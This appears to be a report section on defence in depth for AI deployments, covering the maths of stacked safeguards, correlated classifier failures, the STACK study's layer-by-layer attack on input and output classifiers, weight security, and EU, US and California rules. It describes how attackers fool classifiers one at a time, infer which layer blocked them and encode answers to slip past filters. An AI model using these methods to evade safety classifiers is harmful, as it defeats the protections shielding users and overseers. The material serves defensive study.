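Security engineers call the use of several layers of protection defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers but nobody says what a layer is worth. Let m_i be the share of attacks that layer i fails to stop. If the layers' failures are unrelated to one another, the share that gets past all n of them is

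m₁ × m₂ × … × m_n

If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and a separate classifier stops 95% of the rest, 0.25% of harmful requests get through (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

That calculation assumes nobody has broken into the system. If the model and the classifier run on the same node, an intruder who controls it can remove the refusals and skip the classifier, and all the requests may get through. Let c be the chance that an intruder controls the node when a harmful request arrives, and f the share of harmful requests that get through in that case. The overall share is then

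c·f + (1 − c) × 0.0025

If c = 1%, for example, and both safeguards are on the node, then f = 1 and the result is about 1.25%, five times the original figure. Four-fifths of that comes from the small chance of a break-in. The operator could try to reduce the result by improving the classifier or by moving it off the node.

| Classifier | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|
| On the same node, stops 95% | 1.25% |
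| On the same node, stops 99% | 1.05% |
| On a separate machine, stops 95% | 0.30% |

Moving the classifier helps far more than improving it. The last row assumes that the intruder can't break into the second machine and that the classifier catches an altered model's answers as often as an ordinary model's. The second assumption is optimistic because an intruder could make the node disguise its answers, for example by encoding them.

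### Separate machines, credentials and administrators

Putting the filter on a separate machine from the inference engine adds little protection if the same password opens both. The account that runs the inference engine should have no access to the filter's machine, and the filter should sit on the only route out for answers. Different people should administer the two machines, because otherwise an attacker who deceives or bribes one administrator compromises both safeguards.

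A filter of this kind protects the service's users from an altered model, but an intruder on the node can still read the model's answers there. The operator therefore also needs to restrict the node's other outgoing connections.

Logs need the same separation. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, recommends backup storage that nobody can change afterwards, especially for logs. It also recommends storing a model's hashes and encryption keys in a secure vault, away from the encrypted model.

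For AI agents, permission to use tools may be the most important thing to separate from the node that runs the agent. If the node holds the passwords for a company's email and payments, an intruder there can use them without going through the model. A safer design keeps the passwords in another service, which checks each action against what the user has allowed. That service can reject a request to delete a database even if the request comes from an altered model.

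This protection doesn't prevent harmful uses of a permission the agent needs for its work. The shopping agent with the poisoned template, for instance, had a legitimate reason to handle card details, so a permission service could have blocked the transfer to an unknown server only if it had also restricted where the agent could send data.

Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to the connections between protected buildings in their draft for SL5. They require two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. This works best when the two products have little in common. Safety classifiers may be more alike than they look, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which language models from different vendors gave the same wrong answer in most of the cases that both got wrong. A classifier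 from another company therefore may not catch what the main model misses.

### Layers can also fail without a break-in

In the 95% example, the classifier stopped 95% of the requests that the model failed to refuse. Operators often measure a classifier on all harmful requests instead. This may make them too optimistic, because a request that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the classifier.

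Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If they miss a share p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their failures have correlation ρ, the fraction that gets past both is 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ. A correlation of 0.3 would let 1.7% of harmful requests through, nearly seven times as many as if the layers failed independently. The second layer would still help, since the first alone would let through 5%.

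Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, with 100 harmful requests. They attacked each safeguard separately and found that many of the same requests succeeded against different safeguards. But the successful requests also overlapped between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Much of the overlap therefore seems to occur because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard.

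Some of the seven safeguards also helped far more than others. A classifier cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the others made no clear difference. A second attack, which used one-thirtieth of the search effort, got past the classifier 19% of the time. An operator using all seven safeguards would have been relying mostly on the classifier, and how well it worked depended on the attack.

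Measuring the layers separately made the whole system look better than it was. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the assembled system than the separate measurements had predicted. The assembled system also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the predicted 60%.

### STACK

An attacker can also defeat the layers one at a time. To test this, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer system in *STACK*. A classifier checked each request, Qwen3-14B answered it, and another classifier checked the answer. Both classifiers were copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, given instructions and a few examples instead of special training.

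The classifiers were allowed to reject 15% of harmless requests, which would be too high for most real services but made the attacker's task harder. The test requests came from ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no innocent purpose. An attack counted as a success only if an automated judge gave the answer the highest harmfulness rating.

An ordinary attack rewrote each request in up to 40 persuasive ways. It worked well on the unprotected model but never succeeded against the full system. On its own, that result would have looked like strong evidence for layered defence.

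The researchers then attacked each layer in turn. They kept the persuasive rewordings for the model and searched for text that made the first classifier accept harmful requests. They then searched for text that made the second classifier accept harmful answers, and used the prompt to instruct the model to include it in its reply. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of the requests. Finding the text took 507 hours of computing on H100 GPUs, which a determined criminal could afford.

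This version of the attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues report that the interface for Claude Opus 4 revealed this directly, and that attackers could infer it for GPT-5 from clues across successive requests. The researchers found vulnerabilities in both products by attacking the components separately, but the 71% figure applies only to their own system.

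In a second experiment, the researchers prepared the attack on a substitute system they controlled, then used it on the original. It succeeded on 33% of requests and took only 15 GPU-hours. However, they chose the most promising text by testing it on the target's individual components, so an attacker without that access might do somewhat worse.

The layers still provided some protection, because even the best version of the attack succeeded less often than the ordinary attack did on the unprotected model. The system checked each answer only after it was complete. A classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it would reach the harmful content before the text meant to fool it, and McKenzie and colleagues expect this would defeat their transferred attack.

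They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every check even after a request has failed one, so that response times don't reveal which layer blocked it. They also advise companies not to publish their classifiers or close relatives of them. An intruder who copied a private classifier's weights could test attacks on it as often as necessary, so those weights need protection too, even though the classifier can't answer harmful questions.

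### Where should the effort go first?

Lee argues for concentrating defences on the serving side. Fixing a weakness in a deployed model's weights requires expensive retraining, whereas an operator can change a rate limit or block an account immediately. The same controls work for any model and against many kinds of attack. Lee compares them to the tools that payment networks use to keep card fraud to about 0.07% of transaction value.

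This is a good argument about attackers who use the service as customers, through their own accounts or stolen ones. But serving-side controls do nothing about a stolen copy of the weights, and an intruder in the serving stack may be able to turn them off. Operators may also struggle to tell how well these controls work. Lee trained a detector on simulated user sessions, and it scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the imperfect labels that a real safety team would have.

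The case for training and data filtering is that a stolen copy of a model keeps only the defences built into the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because their filtered models resisted thousands of steps of further training on the material that had been filtered out. But they present filtering as one layer of defence and don't argue that it should come before the others.

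The best objection to filtering is that it covers too little. It probably can't remove the ability to write malicious software, and someone who alters a model to insert false answers or steal passwords doesn't need it to know hazardous biology. Nobody has published a test of filtering on a frontier model, so a developer that relied on it would also be taking a large risk with its most capable system.

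RAND's 2024 report and Thiergart et al. both put the security of the weights first. The report calls the weights the "critical leverage point" because they hold the model's abilities. Thiergart et al. add that a laboratory close to automating AI research may get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. A thief would then gain much more than free use of a chatbot, and the laboratory could not make the weights secret again.

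Critics of this priority can point out that the known breaches have mostly involved keys, conversations and other data. Keeping the weights secret has no value for a company serving an open model. Even at a leading laboratory, measures designed only to prevent copying would leave the running model open to alteration. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues partly answers this objection because it also aims to protect the integrity and availability of models.

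Each of the three positions suits a different attacker, so they conflict less than they seem to. For a laboratory with secret frontier weights, the third position is the most convincing, because theft is permanent while an operator can repair a faulty filter. A company deploying someone else's open model should put most of its effort into securing the serving stack and checking for tampering.

The order of the work also depends on how long each defence takes. A developer has to filter the data before training, and a secure building or a new chip takes years, but an operator can add a rate limit in an afternoon. A laboratory that waits for evidence of an attack before choosing its priorities will therefore have time only for serving-side measures.

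### What the European Union asks for

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the European Union's AI Act. Following it is optional, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer who declines must demonstrate compliance another way. Enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

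For the most capable models, the Code separates safety from security. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering training data among the safety measures and protecting unreleased weights among the security measures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that signatories must name the kinds of attacker their security should stop. The Code itself does not set a security level such as SL3.

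The security commitment in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) refers to unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Altering a model usually requires unauthorised access, so the wording could cover tampering, but the detailed measures are mostly about copying. They include a register of every device that stores the weights, alerts when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device, encryption, and limits on the rate of output. Background checks cover people with write access as well as those with read access. The specific measure against sabotage is to check training data for signs of tampering, which would not catch a change to the finished weights.

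The Code covers alteration more fully in its rules on testing than in its security measures. The testing rules require developers to assess how well their safety measures work under attack, with fine-tuning attacks given as an example. A developer could therefore learn from the required tests that its model's refusals are easy to remove, but the security measures include little about detecting their removal.

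The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing an inferior model, but much less sense for tampering, because an altered model can harm its users even when better models are available.

### What US agencies and California ask for

The NSA's guidance gives tampering much more attention. It is for organisations that run models developed by others, especially on their own premises or in private clouds. It tells them to check hashes and digital signatures, scan continuously for tampering, and watch a model's configuration for unauthorised changes. They should also be able to quickly restore the last known good version. The guidance also recommends requiring two people for access to the weights.

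This advice covers both theft and alteration, and some of the configuration advice would apply to a changed system prompt or template. But it is voluntary and dates from April 2024, before most of the attacks on GPUs and inference engines. In March 2026, the agency published guidance on the AI supply chain. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists the six components the guidance covers: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services.

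NIST is preparing more detailed instructions for applying SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. The project was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". It aims to protect the integrity as well as the confidentiality of components that include weights and configuration settings. NIST has published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but has not yet published the instructions for language models. Thiergart and colleagues based their SL5 draft on the same catalogue, which could make the two easier to combine.

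Outside government, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that attackers may steal or alter a deployed model's weights, but it links all six of the controls it lists to threats of model theft rather than tampering. Several of these controls rely on encryption, which keeps a thief from reading a file but doesn't by itself prove that nobody has changed it.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. Developers must follow the framework they publish, but the law sets no minimum standard of security and lets them withhold details that would weaken their security if published.

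Its reporting rules are narrower. Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is physically injured as a result. The developer then has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that discovered the theft of a frontier model before the thief had used it would not have to report the theft under this provision. The European Code asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

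Neither California's definition nor the European list of breaches mentions changes to a system prompt, chat template or filter. Such a change could still count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European Code if it did enough damage. California's reference to modification covers only the weights, so that part of the law would not apply to an intruder who made a model harmful by changing the software around it.
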